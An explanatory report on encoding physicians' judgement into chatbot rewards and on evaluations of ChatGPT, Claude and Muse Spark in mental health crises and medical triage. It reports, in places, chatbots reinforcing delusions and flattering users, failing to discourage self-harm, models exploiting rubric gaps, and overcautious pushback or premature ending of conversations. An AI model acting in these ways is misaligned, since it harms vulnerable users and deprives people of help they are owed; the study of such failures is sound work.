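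A reply's advantage also depends on the other replies in its group. If reply 3 had also advised emergency care, it would have earned 15 points, and the advantage of reply 2 would have dropped from +0.36 to −0.23 even though reply 2 was unchanged. The 10-point criterion would then have had no effect on the advantages, because it would have added the same amount to all four scores. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that when every reply in a group gets the same score, the advantages are all zero and the model learns little or nothing. They therefore designed their reward to preserve partial credit and left out prompts with fewer than four criteria.

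A criterion can't change the model's behaviour if none of the sampled responses meets it. For example, a physician may notice that a model never asks about other medicines and write a criterion that gives 10 points for asking, but it has no effect until a sampled response asks. The developer may have to sample more responses, or first use written examples to get the model to start asking. A criterion also has no effect when the model always meets it, but this is harmless because the model already does what the criterion rewards.

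Adding up points can also misrepresent the physician's overall judgement. Under the rubric above, a reply that asks about duration and admits uncertainty but never mentions emergency care earns 8 points. One that sends the father to hospital and gives an unsupported dose, and does nothing else, earns 4. Most physicians comparing the two would presumably prefer the second, and a preference label would have recorded that. Whoever writes a rubric has to foresee such combinations, and the model can learn to exploit the ones they miss.

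Zheng and colleagues' Chinese medical test limits this kind of compensation with a threshold. Each case has 30 criteria, and a response receives no credit until it meets 10 of them, after which each further one adds to the score. They chose 10 because physicians' written answers met 10.19 criteria on average. However, all 30 criteria count equally, so a response can pass the threshold while missing the most important one. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave weighting the criteria and penalising unsafe advice to future work.

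### Other ways to encode a judgement

The oldest alternative is to train the model to imitate experts' ideal answers. Lambert suggests that 1,000 to 10,000 good examples can be enough for a particular field, and names healthcare and law as areas where people still need to write them. Ideal answers can introduce behaviour that the model never produces on its own, so imitation is useful preparation for GRPO. But imitation gives a sentence telling the patient to go to hospital no more weight than an equally long greeting, and it doesn't teach the model which departures from the ideal answer would be harmless and which would be dangerous.

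Experts can also describe good and bad behaviour for a whole class of conversations. OpenAI's guides of this kind, which it calls taxonomies, each set out desired and undesired responses for one kind of sensitive conversation. A developer could turn such a guide into a reward by giving each description a value and having a grader decide which description a response fits, much as OpenAI did in GPT-4's safety training. One guide can serve thousands of conversations, but the experts can't specify the details of each, so the grader has to judge, for instance, whether a user who is "tired of everything" is describing a bad week or a crisis.

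A more elaborate approach derives general principles from individual judgements. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) began with 7,034 medical questions, each with two responses. Three physicians labelled every pair, and the majority decided which response was better. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric that might explain each choice. One physician marked errors, unclear wording and missing points in the draft, and another checked the changes. About three quarters of the rubrics needed only one round of review, and none needed more than three.

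The researchers next grouped similar criteria and worked with physicians to distil them into 119 principles. They organised these by how urgent the question is, how uncertain the answer is, whether the user is a professional, and what kind of help the user wants. For cases that might be urgent, one principle is to use calm language and give steps in a clear order, including when and where to seek care. For a new question, GPT-5.1 identifies the relevant principles and rewrites them as 7 to 20 criteria that a grader can check. The team used this method to produce rubrics for another 16,872 questions without consulting physicians on any of them.

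The procedure recovers some of what a preference label discards, but a model drafts the reasons and the physicians correct them. If the draft omits a physician's reason for preferring a reply, the physician has to notice and add it. Distillation then favours reasons that recur, so a warning that matters for one rare disease may appear in a single rubric and never become a principle, even though knowing such exceptions is part of being a specialist.

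### Cost, reasoning and inspection

The encodings differ in what they demand from experts, how much reasoning they keep, and what an outsider could learn by examining them.

| Encoding | Cost in expert time | How much reasoning survives | How easily an outsider can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | Low for each label, but training needs many | The verdict, without reasons | Poorly, since the reasons are spread through the reward model's weights |
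| Ideal answers | High for each answer, though a few thousand may be enough | Whatever the answer makes explicit | Answers are readable, but their effect on the model is hard to trace |
| Rubrics for single cases | High from scratch, much lower when a model drafts them | Reasons and their weights for that case | Well, down to single criteria |
| Taxonomies | Substantial at first, then spread over many conversations | Reasons that apply to a type of conversation | Well, if the rewards attached to them are also known |
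| General principles | Substantial at first, then very low for each new question | Recurring reasons, with few exceptions | Easy to read, but hard to trace to a particular expert |

Costs are hard to compare because projects count different things. Lambert calls a contract of around $500,000 for preference data small, and expects the buyer to throw away much of the early material while the two sides refine the instructions. By contrast, Lyu and colleagues report 632 hours of physicians' time at $24 an hour, or $15,172.80. The physicians spent about five and a half minutes on each of the 7,034 questions. If that time covers the three labels as well as the reviews, they worked very quickly and may have approved some drafts without examining them closely.

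Writing everything from scratch is far slower. Zheng and colleagues' physicians took 8 to 16 hours per case, depending on its difficulty, and reviewers spent another 2 to 4. That work included writing the case, a reference answer and 30 criteria, so the rubric alone would have taken less time. Even so, the difference explains why developers want models to write the first draft, and why experts tend to move from writing to editing.

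A rubric keeps more of the experts' reasoning than a label does, but it is not always a more faithful reward, because it leaves out whatever the experts cannot put into words, which a label still reflects. A rubric loses little when the reasons are easy to state, as when experts judge whether a reply tells a patient to go to hospital. A developer could also use both, and check whether experts prefer the response that earns more points on the rubric.

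Outsiders can inspect and correct a rubric more easily than a reward model. Anyone can read HealthBench's criteria, find one that seems wrong and recalculate the scores without it. A physician's mistaken preference can't be removed from a reward model in the same way, and outsiders can only test responses and infer from the scores what the model has learned. Even with a rubric, the grader may interpret a criterion differently from the physician who wrote it.

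Even a rubric that physicians have written clearly is no easier for the public to examine than a reward model if the company keeps it private. Lambert knows of no openly released model whose developers have published all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and notes that developers don't normally publish their labelling instructions. OpenAI did release its instructions for InstructGPT's contractors, but the document later disappeared from the web, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy.

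## Did outside clinicians change how chatbots respond to people in distress?

The best-documented case of clinicians helping to change a chatbot is OpenAI's October 3, 2025 update to GPT-5. OpenAI published results and two sample replies, but not the taxonomies or the clinicians' ratings, so outsiders can only infer the clinicians' contribution from how the model's behaviour changed.

The update addressed failures that OpenAI had already admitted. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and believes they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might mistake this for play and reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity. OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might direct a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicide, then many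 messages later give an answer it should have withheld.

### How the clinicians took part

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from OpenAI's network contributed to the update. OpenAI doesn't say how many of them wrote, analysed or rated responses, so the 170 could include many who only advised.

OpenAI describes the work as a five-step process. Staff map the kinds of harm that might occur, then measure them using tests, real conversations and user research. Outside experts in mental health and safety review the resulting definitions and policies. The company then post-trains the model and changes the product. Finally, it checks whether the changes worked and repeats steps where needed. Throughout, staff refine the taxonomies they use to teach the model and score it.

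In this account, the experts join at the third step to review definitions the company has already drafted. They could also have influenced the training if the model learned to imitate their ideal responses. Neither role would mean that the experts drove reinforcement learning, and OpenAI says only that it post-trained the model.

One of the sample replies illustrates the company's aim. A frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The model takes the fear seriously but says that no outside force can do this. It leads the user through a calming exercise, suggests contacting a professional, a trusted friend or a crisis line, and invites the user to keep talking.

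### Three measurements of the change

OpenAI measured the update in production traffic, in automated tests and through clinicians' ratings.

| Measurement | Compared with | Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in non-compliant responses, production traffic | GPT-5, August 15 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Compliant responses, automated tests | GPT-5, August 15 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
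| Fall in undesired responses, clinicians' ratings | GPT-4o | 39% (677 responses) | 52% (630 responses) | 42% (507 responses) |

The production figures describe real users, but OpenAI published only the relative change. A 65% fall could take the rate of non-compliant responses from 30% to about 10%, or from 3% to about 1%. The relevant conversations are also very rare. OpenAI estimates that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

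Signs of a mental health crisis are rare in messages, which makes their rate hard to measure reliably. About one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a million messages contain about 100. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless message in a thousand would add about 1,000 false alarms, and a small adjustment to the detector could change the reported rate considerably. The self-harm figure is also harder to interpret because OpenAI attributes it to "additional safeguards" as well as the improved model.

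In the more controlled automated tests, a model grader scored both versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of the three areas. The share of failing responses fell from 73% to 8% on mental health, from 23% to 9% on self-harm, and from 50% to 3% on emotional reliance. These are large changes for an update released seven weeks after the version it replaced.

However, OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so almost any other model would look better by comparison. The standard for "compliant" may also be lower than the word suggests. The system card addendum reports nearly identical scores for mental health and emotional reliance under the label "not_unsafe", which means that a response contains nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. A reply could meet that standard and still not be what a psychiatrist would recommend. OpenAI also used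 its own taxonomies both to train and to score the model, so a high score shows that the model learned what the company wanted, but not whether this helps someone in a crisis.

The clinicians' ratings come closest to answering this question, because professionals judged the finished model. But the clinicians compared the October version with GPT-4o, so their result includes every change between two generations of model. OpenAI had reported in August that the first GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer non-ideal responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If this figure and the clinicians' 39% measured the same thing, then for every 100 undesired responses from GPT-4o, the August version would have given at most 75 and the October version 61. The October update would then have reduced undesired responses by at most about 19%. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different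 tests.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's charts that the share of desired responses on self-harm was about 40% for GPT-4o, 80% for the August version of GPT-5 and 92% for the October version. On these figures, roughly three quarters of the improvement came before October. Clinicians may still have contributed to that earlier improvement, since OpenAI was already working with more than 90 physicians by August. Neither version of GPT-5 is therefore a clean example of a model trained without them.

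The clinicians' results are also hard to reconcile with the grader's. The grader failed the October version on 8% of the mental health conversations. If the clinicians had also found 8% of its responses undesired, the 39% fall from GPT-4o would mean that GPT-4o's rate was only 13%. Yet the grader failed the August GPT-5, which OpenAI considers better than GPT-4o, on 73%. Either the clinicians saw quite different conversations, or they judged a considerably larger share of the October version's responses undesired than the grader did. The clinicians also disagreed with one another in about a quarter of cases.

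### What else changed in the update

The test results in the addendum can be used to check for side effects. OpenAI compared the August and October versions on 13 categories of disallowed text, and the October version did better on all but extremism, where its score fell from 0.933 to 0.925. It also did slightly worse on two of the six tests that combine images with text. These declines are small enough to be chance. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. With that many questions, the rise is probably real, so the update may have made the model a little less reliable on facts.

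Judging by the same scores, OpenAI seems to have trained the October version specifically to handle mental health and emotional reliance. Its scores in those two areas rose by 65 and 47 percentage points. It also improved in areas where psychiatrists had no obvious part, such as avoiding exploitative sexual content (from 0.785 to 0.910), but no other score rose by more than 12.5 points. General improvements in safety are unlikely to explain a gap of that size, even allowing for the way OpenAI chose the test cases. However, the company might have achieved much the same with taxonomies written by its staff, and it has published no results from a version trained without the clinicians' help.

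### Risk that builds up over a conversation

A request for help with a farewell letter is alarming if the person wrote an hour earlier that they could not go on, though it would be ordinary from someone changing jobs. OpenAI's work in 2026 has focused on such cases. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. It also mentioned that a California court had combined several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding.

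The main changes followed in May. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company worked with mental health experts to update its policies and training to help the model recognise warning signs that emerge gradually. It also introduced safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can consult when there is a serious safety concern. A separate model writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

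Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when the system should create a summary, how much earlier context was relevant, and how long the model should consider it. These are clinical judgements, because someone who mentioned suicide last night is in a different position from someone who mentioned it last year. But they affect what information the model receives, so they could change its replies without any reinforcement learning.

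In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. When the warning signs came from separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, which suggests that the extra caution didn't affect ordinary chats.

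In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. A model that already responded safely 95% of the time could not have improved by the 50% reported in May, so the two tests must measure different failures. An October chart covers long conversations in which users ask for self-harm instructions, while the May tests cover danger that becomes clear only over time. A model could therefore score high on the first kind of conversation and still have plenty of room to improve on the second.

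OpenAI has also continued to change parts of ChatGPT other than the model. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative whom the company may notify if its systems and reviewers detect a concern. This might help someone in danger even if the model's replies did not change.

### Anthropic's training on suicide and self-harm

OpenAI says a lot about its outside experts but little about its training method. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives more detail about training in *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (2025), where it says it uses reinforcement learning to shape Claude's responses on suicide and self-harm. The reward generally reflects preference data collected from people and data that the company generates from its own ideas about Claude's character. Anthropic doesn't describe the people who supplied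 the preferences as clinicians, and the experts who advise on what Claude should and shouldn't do in these conversations work in-house.

Outside experts contribute mostly to the product. ThroughLine, which maintains a network of crisis helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies the resources in a banner that appears when a classifier detects possible risk. Anthropic also worked with ThroughLine on how to respond with empathy to people in crisis. By December 2025, Anthropic had begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which is gathering advice from clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal thoughts. Anthropic expects this advice to inform later training, so the advice can't explain the results Anthropic had already published.

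Those results show a clear change between generations of Claude. On single messages that involved clear risk, Claude Opus 4.1 already responded appropriately 97.2% of the time, and Opus 4.5 did so 98.6% of the time. In longer conversations, the rate rose from 56% to 86%. In the hardest test, the models had to pick up partway through real conversations in which an older model had sometimes responded badly. Opus 4.1 recovered in 36% of cases and Opus 4.5 in 91%.

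Anthropic ran these tests without Claude's system prompt, so the improvement must come from the model rather than from new standing instructions. OpenAI's production figures lack this control. However, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 differ in many respects, as do GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Anthropic doesn't isolate the effect of training Claude to respond to distress. The two companies' percentages aren't directly comparable because the companies used different conversations and standards. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a cross-sector primer, finds that AI companies are inconsistent in documenting how they detect risk and judge success.

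Anthropic's results on flattery are less encouraging and show that improving one behaviour can worsen another. When Anthropic asked its models to continue older conversations in which Claude may have been too agreeable, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says it trained Haiku to push back more, which some users found excessive, and reduced this tendency in Opus. How much a model should contradict a vulnerable person is partly a clinical question, but Anthropic describes the choice as its own.

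Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that reviews technology for families, reported in March on tests of Claude using accounts representing teenagers, although Anthropic requires users to be adults. Claude offered crisis resources when testers mentioned self-harm, and held firm when they pushed back or tried to change the subject. Common Sense Media still concluded that teenagers should not use Claude for emotional support, because it could not reliably judge when to inform, when to listen and when to refer someone elsewhere.

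### Independent tests of the same behaviour

The most useful outside evidence on the October update would be independent clinicians' ratings of ChatGPT's responses from before and after it. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, by Amandeep Jutla and colleagues, provides ratings from before the update. On August 28 and 29, 2025, they gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 prompts containing signs of psychosis and 79 ordinary ones. Clinicians who did not know which version had answered rated each response. The odds of a less appropriate response were about 9 times higher for psychotic prompts than for ordinary ones with GPT-5, 14 times with GPT-4o, and 43 times with the free service.

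Jutla told The Washington Times (2026) that the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o was not statistically meaningful, despite OpenAI's claims of improved safety. The confidence intervals are wide enough to include a moderate improvement, so the study doesn't refute those claims. It also confirms that the August version had serious faults for the October update to correct. JAMA Network, which published the study, adds that people at risk of psychosis may be overrepresented among the poor, who are presumably more likely to use the free service.

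Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, come closer to comparing the model before and after the update. They had a language model play a trusting user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each, on subjects such as conspiracies, mania and signs hidden in everyday noise. They compared their results from early October 2025 with those of an earlier project that had used the same prompts in mid-August. Both projects used the API, the interface through which other software reaches the model. According to OpenAI's documentation, it provided the version then used in ChatGPT.

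In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as protective behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting help. By October, it showed more protective than harmful behaviour. GPT-4o's behaviour on the same prompts had barely changed, so differences in how the two teams ran the test are unlikely to explain GPT-5's change. Kirgis and colleagues don't mention the October 3 update, but the timing fits. A model graded the conversations for this comparison. Two research assistants also graded the October conversations and found about 2.6 times as much protective as harmful behaviour.

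This is good evidence, from researchers who did not work on OpenAI's taxonomies, that GPT-5's behaviour changed substantially. It does not show whether clinicians contributed to the change. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 to company policy, after months of public criticism and lawsuits. That pressure might have led OpenAI to make its model less agreeable even without expert advice.

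Some of the improvement may not have lasted. On October 14, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns and could now relax most of the restrictions. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports that 12% of GPT-5's responses to prompts about self-harm and suicide were harmful, compared with 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. The pattern was similar for eating disorders and substance abuse. Nothing links these results to Altman's decision, but they are a reason not to assume that a model keeps what its predecessor learned.

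The later models did better in other tests. 404 Media describes an experiment in which GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were safer than GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini during a simulated delusion that ran for up to 116 turns. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Each model received a conversation up to a certain point, and a grader judged its next reply. Delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, appeared in 50.3% of GPT-4o's replies and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 also discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant cases, compared with 25% in the original conversations. An OpenAI grant partly funded the work.

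In this study, GPT-4 Turbo, which came before GPT-4o, showed delusional behaviour only 32.3% of the time, so GPT-4o was a weak baseline for OpenAI's comparison by clinicians. The original replies, most of them from GPT-4o, showed such behaviour 86.2% of the time, but the rate fell to 50.3% when GPT-4o answered again, without any deliberate retraining. Moore and colleagues attribute this mainly to selecting conversations that went badly, though missing features such as ChatGPT's memory may also have contributed. OpenAI's automated tests avoid part of this selection problem because the company also ran the August model on them, but they still concentrate on that model's weak points.

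Long conversations remained a problem. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the conversation history, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41.1%.

Independent researchers also disagree with OpenAI about what a good response is. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from a fictional user developing psychosis. Four psychology students rated the replies. GPT-5.1 Instant first raised a clinical explanation on day 7 and held to it from day 21, while GPT-4o first raised one on day 22. But GPT-5.1 never advised the user to step away from the chatbot, which Claude Opus 4.5 did on 23 of the 30 days. Because the user's delusion involved the AI itself, Sterna and colleagues count GPT-5.1's continued companionship as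 a failure to protect him. By that standard, inviting the user to keep talking, as OpenAI's sample reply does, would be a fault.

A model can also be too cautious. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that Anthropic had trained to push back, suggested ending the conversation as early as day 3, which Sterna and colleagues consider premature. They ran only one conversation with each model, so the exact days matter less than the contrast between models.

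OpenAI's models show a similar trade-off. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, used their company's automated grader to score 2,100 responses. GPT-5-mini recognised crises better than GPT-4o (9.20 out of 10 against 8.41), but its advice was less safe (9.28 against 9.70). The two models scored almost the same for empathy, although many users had complained that newer models were colder. In a scenario about a minor who self-harms, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

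Clinicians can also design the tests. *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (Axios, 2026) reports that 50 licensed clinicians wrote 300 role plays about suicide for Mpathic, a company that AI developers pay for advice on such conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest of six models, and GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies. All six did worse on eating disorders, where users often describe dangerous behaviour as discipline or fitness. For example, a model trained to be helpful will readily plan a 500-calorie diet, which a clinician would immediately recognise as a problem.

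None of these tests measures what happens to patients. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million American conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The rate per conversation fell, but the number of conversations on the subject tripled. The estimate applies OpenAI's percentages to every company's chatbots, so it is very rough.

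Medical records offer more direct evidence, though not yet about the October update. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* finds that interactions with AI that worsened psychosis were most common among patients in their first episode. Many of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o, but the records cannot establish that the model caused them. To find out whether the update helped, researchers would need records from before and after it, along with the patients' conversations with chatbots.

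## What changed in health and teaching after physicians and educators took part?

Only a small share of chatbot conversations are about a mental health crisis. OpenAI says more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, including what a lab result means, how to prepare for an appointment and how to deal with an insurer. Developers have recruited hundreds of physicians to improve the chatbots' answers and report large gains. Independent tests are less favourable, although researchers disagree about how to test a chatbot that is supposed to ask questions before it gives advice.

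### A 71% fall in flagged responses

OpenAI reports that the share of health responses in production traffic with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in the two months to June 18, 2026. Automated monitors flagged the problems. The traffic included billions of health messages a week, so the fall is very unlikely to be due to chance.

OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, and a monitor for factual problems would miss most omissions. OpenAI's *How Dr. Rebecca Soskin Hicks is helping patients navigate care between visits* (2026), a profile of the paediatrician who leads its physician network, lists what the physicians help define beyond accuracy: recognising urgency, asking for missing context, communicating uncertainty and explaining the next step. The 71% figure doesn't directly measure any of these.

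A new model may also have caused the drop. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant to free users in May, in the middle of the two months, and a new model may well make fewer factual mistakes on every subject. OpenAI credits both general advances in its models and the work with physicians. Comparing health with subjects that no outside experts had worked on, such as history or cooking, could separate the two, but the announcement doesn't include that comparison. If flagged problems fell by 71% in those subjects too, the physicians probably had little to do with the drop in health.

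### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI now recommends measuring further progress with HealthBench Professional, its test of models on tasks clinicians use AI for. Physicians wrote the rubrics, but OpenAI built the test and uses it on its own models, as Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* points out. According to The Decoder, about a third of the cases come from physicians deliberately trying to find the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

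OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three generations of its models on this test and on three versions of the original HealthBench. The scores are out of 100 and are adjusted for length.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

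On HealthBench Professional, a response loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's responses averaged 3,185 characters, which reduced its score from 68.2 to 64.7. Its lead over GPT-5.5 is 12.9 points with this length penalty and 11 without it, so most of the improvement came from meeting more of the physicians' criteria and about 2 points from writing shorter responses.

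Scores on the original HealthBench rose by less than 2 points over the same period. OpenAI believes the older test is approaching a noise ceiling, where good models differ mainly by chance, and reports that gains on the newer test have predicted gains on its other internal evaluations much better than gains on the older one. The scores are also consistent with OpenAI's recent work having helped clinicians more than patients.

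Scores on this test can also rise substantially without a newer model. When OpenAI released the test in April 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 alone and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a workspace for health professionals. That 10.9-point difference is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and much of it presumably comes from the workspace's tools and instructions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, about a point below GPT-5.4 alone, although OpenAI's physicians had no known part in training it. Either Anthropic found similar expertise elsewhere, or a generally capable model can meet most of the test's criteria without much help from physicians.

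Benchmarks don't measure whether patients receive better care. OpenAI's profile of Hicks cites a study, coauthored by Hicks, of an AI assistant for clinicians at Penda Health. Across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, diagnostic errors fell by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. These results are much closer to what patients need, but the study tested the value of giving clinicians an assistant, so it doesn't show how much physicians' feedback had improved the underlying model.

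### Meta's thousand physicians

Meta involved even more physicians in Muse Spark, the model it launched on April 8, 2026 for its consumer assistant. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts Muse Spark multimodal reasoning model* (2026) reports that over 1,000 physicians helped Meta compile a clinical training dataset. In Meta's tests, Muse Spark scored 42.8 on HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, and the runner-up, GPT-5.4, scored 40.1.

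Physicians helped curate data for Muse Spark, and Meta used reinforcement learning to train the model, but we do not know whether the two were connected because Meta did not disclose its training data or methods. The physicians might have chosen reliable documents, corrected draft answers or written new ones, and Meta could have used all of this for imitation alone, without basing a reward on it. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes one use of reinforcement learning in Muse Spark, which was to penalise the model for reasoning at excessive length.

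Muse Spark's uneven abilities are some evidence that the physicians mattered. It beat GPT-5.4 in health, where Meta had made a special investment, but trailed it overall (52 to 57 on an index of ten tests by the firm Artificial Analysis) and by more in coding (47 to 57). A general improvement would not produce this pattern. However, Muse Spark also led on reading scientific charts and on a web-browsing test, where physicians presumably played no part, so a lead on one benchmark can have other causes. Meta had also reworked the model's architecture and pretraining.

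Muse Spark's lead in health is also small enough that longer answers could explain it. OpenAI's length adjustment for HealthBench Hard deducts 3.92 points per 500 extra characters, so a lead of 2.7 points equals the deduction for about 340 extra characters, or a few sentences. If Meta did not adjust for length, Muse Spark may have led because it wrote slightly longer answers. Results from different companies are also hard to combine. OpenAI reports an unadjusted 33.8 for GPT-5.5, well below the 40.1 that Meta reports for the older GPT-5.4, which suggests that the two companies ran the test differently.

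### The ChatGPT Health triage study

The best-known independent test of OpenAI's health advice is the Mount Sinai study of triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results. They made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by changing the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned an obstacle such as poor insurance, and whether a misleading remark, such as a friend's reassurance, came with the symptoms. They tested ChatGPT Health on all 960 variants between January 9 and 11, 2026, within days of its launch.

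Each time, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. In 33 of 64 responses about clear emergencies (51.6%), it recommended less urgent care than the physicians thought necessary. In 83 of 128 responses about clearly non-urgent cases (64.8%), it recommended more urgent care than they thought necessary, usually an appointment and never the emergency department.

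Much of the over-triage came from missing information. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95.3% of the non-urgent cases that described only symptoms and history, but 34.4% of those that included findings. It told a young man with a mild sore throat to stay at home in all 16 variants that mentioned a negative strep test, and to see a doctor in 13 of the 16 that did not. The physicians considered home care enough in both versions, but sending him for a strep test is a fairly mild mistake.

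The emergency figure is more serious, but it is based on only four vignettes, covering an asthma attack and a case of diabetic ketoacidosis, each with and without findings. ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. The combined rate of about half therefore comes mostly from asthma and doesn't show that the tool misses half of all emergencies. In a supplementary test, it did not under-triage stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis or a torn aorta in any of 128 responses. Including those responses would reduce the overall rate to 17%.

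Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the service handled textbook emergencies correctly but struggled when time was a factor. In the asthma case, it treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, even though it had identified warning signs. An experienced physician would think about where the patient might be in three hours. A developer would hope to get this kind of judgement from physicians, but in January the model did not apply it reliably.

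Ramaswamy and colleagues also found a fault that training the model might not fix. They tested variants of a case in which a 27-year-old reported thinking about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 variants without lab results and in none of the 16 that included normal lab results. The banner belongs to the platform, so improving the model's replies would not necessarily make it appear.

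OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was a "misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT performs in real-world scenarios. According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), OpenAI objected to the study's design because it had built the service for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for verdicts on a single message. The company added that only a limited number of users had access while it worked on safety.

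The objection has some merit, because the researchers told the model to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first. OpenAI's physicians try to encourage models to ask for missing context, so the test excluded a behaviour they may have improved. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real patients give less complete information than a clinician's vignette does, so the service is unlikely to do better with them. Both points could be true, and the study can't show whether follow-up questions would make up for what patients leave out.

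### Same cases, different answer formats

In a replication, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the result depends on the form of the question and answer. They gave one variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but did not test ChatGPT Health itself. With the original prompts, the models gave an acceptable recommendation 81.8% of the time, close to ChatGPT Health's 80.0% on the same variants.

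The researchers then rewrote the vignettes as a patient might phrase them, without adding or removing facts. They also let the models answer in their own words instead of choosing a letter for one of the four levels. The table gives the under-triage rate on the four emergency vignettes.

| Wording of the case | Model chooses a letter | Model answers freely |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.7% | 35.4% |
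| Patient's own words | 20.8% | 50.0% |

The models' answers were less alarming than the 50% figure, which appears to confirm the original finding. Given ketoacidosis without lab results, the tested models typically recognised it and told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. Two language models had to assign each answer to one of the four levels while ignoring any "if" conditions, and they often recorded this advice as care within 24 to 48 hours. When the tested models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose the emergency department all 12 times.

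About 60% of all free answers made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked a direct question. A test that ends after one reply can't score such answers properly, because the patient never gets to respond. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important experiment missing from this research is a test with scripted patient replies.

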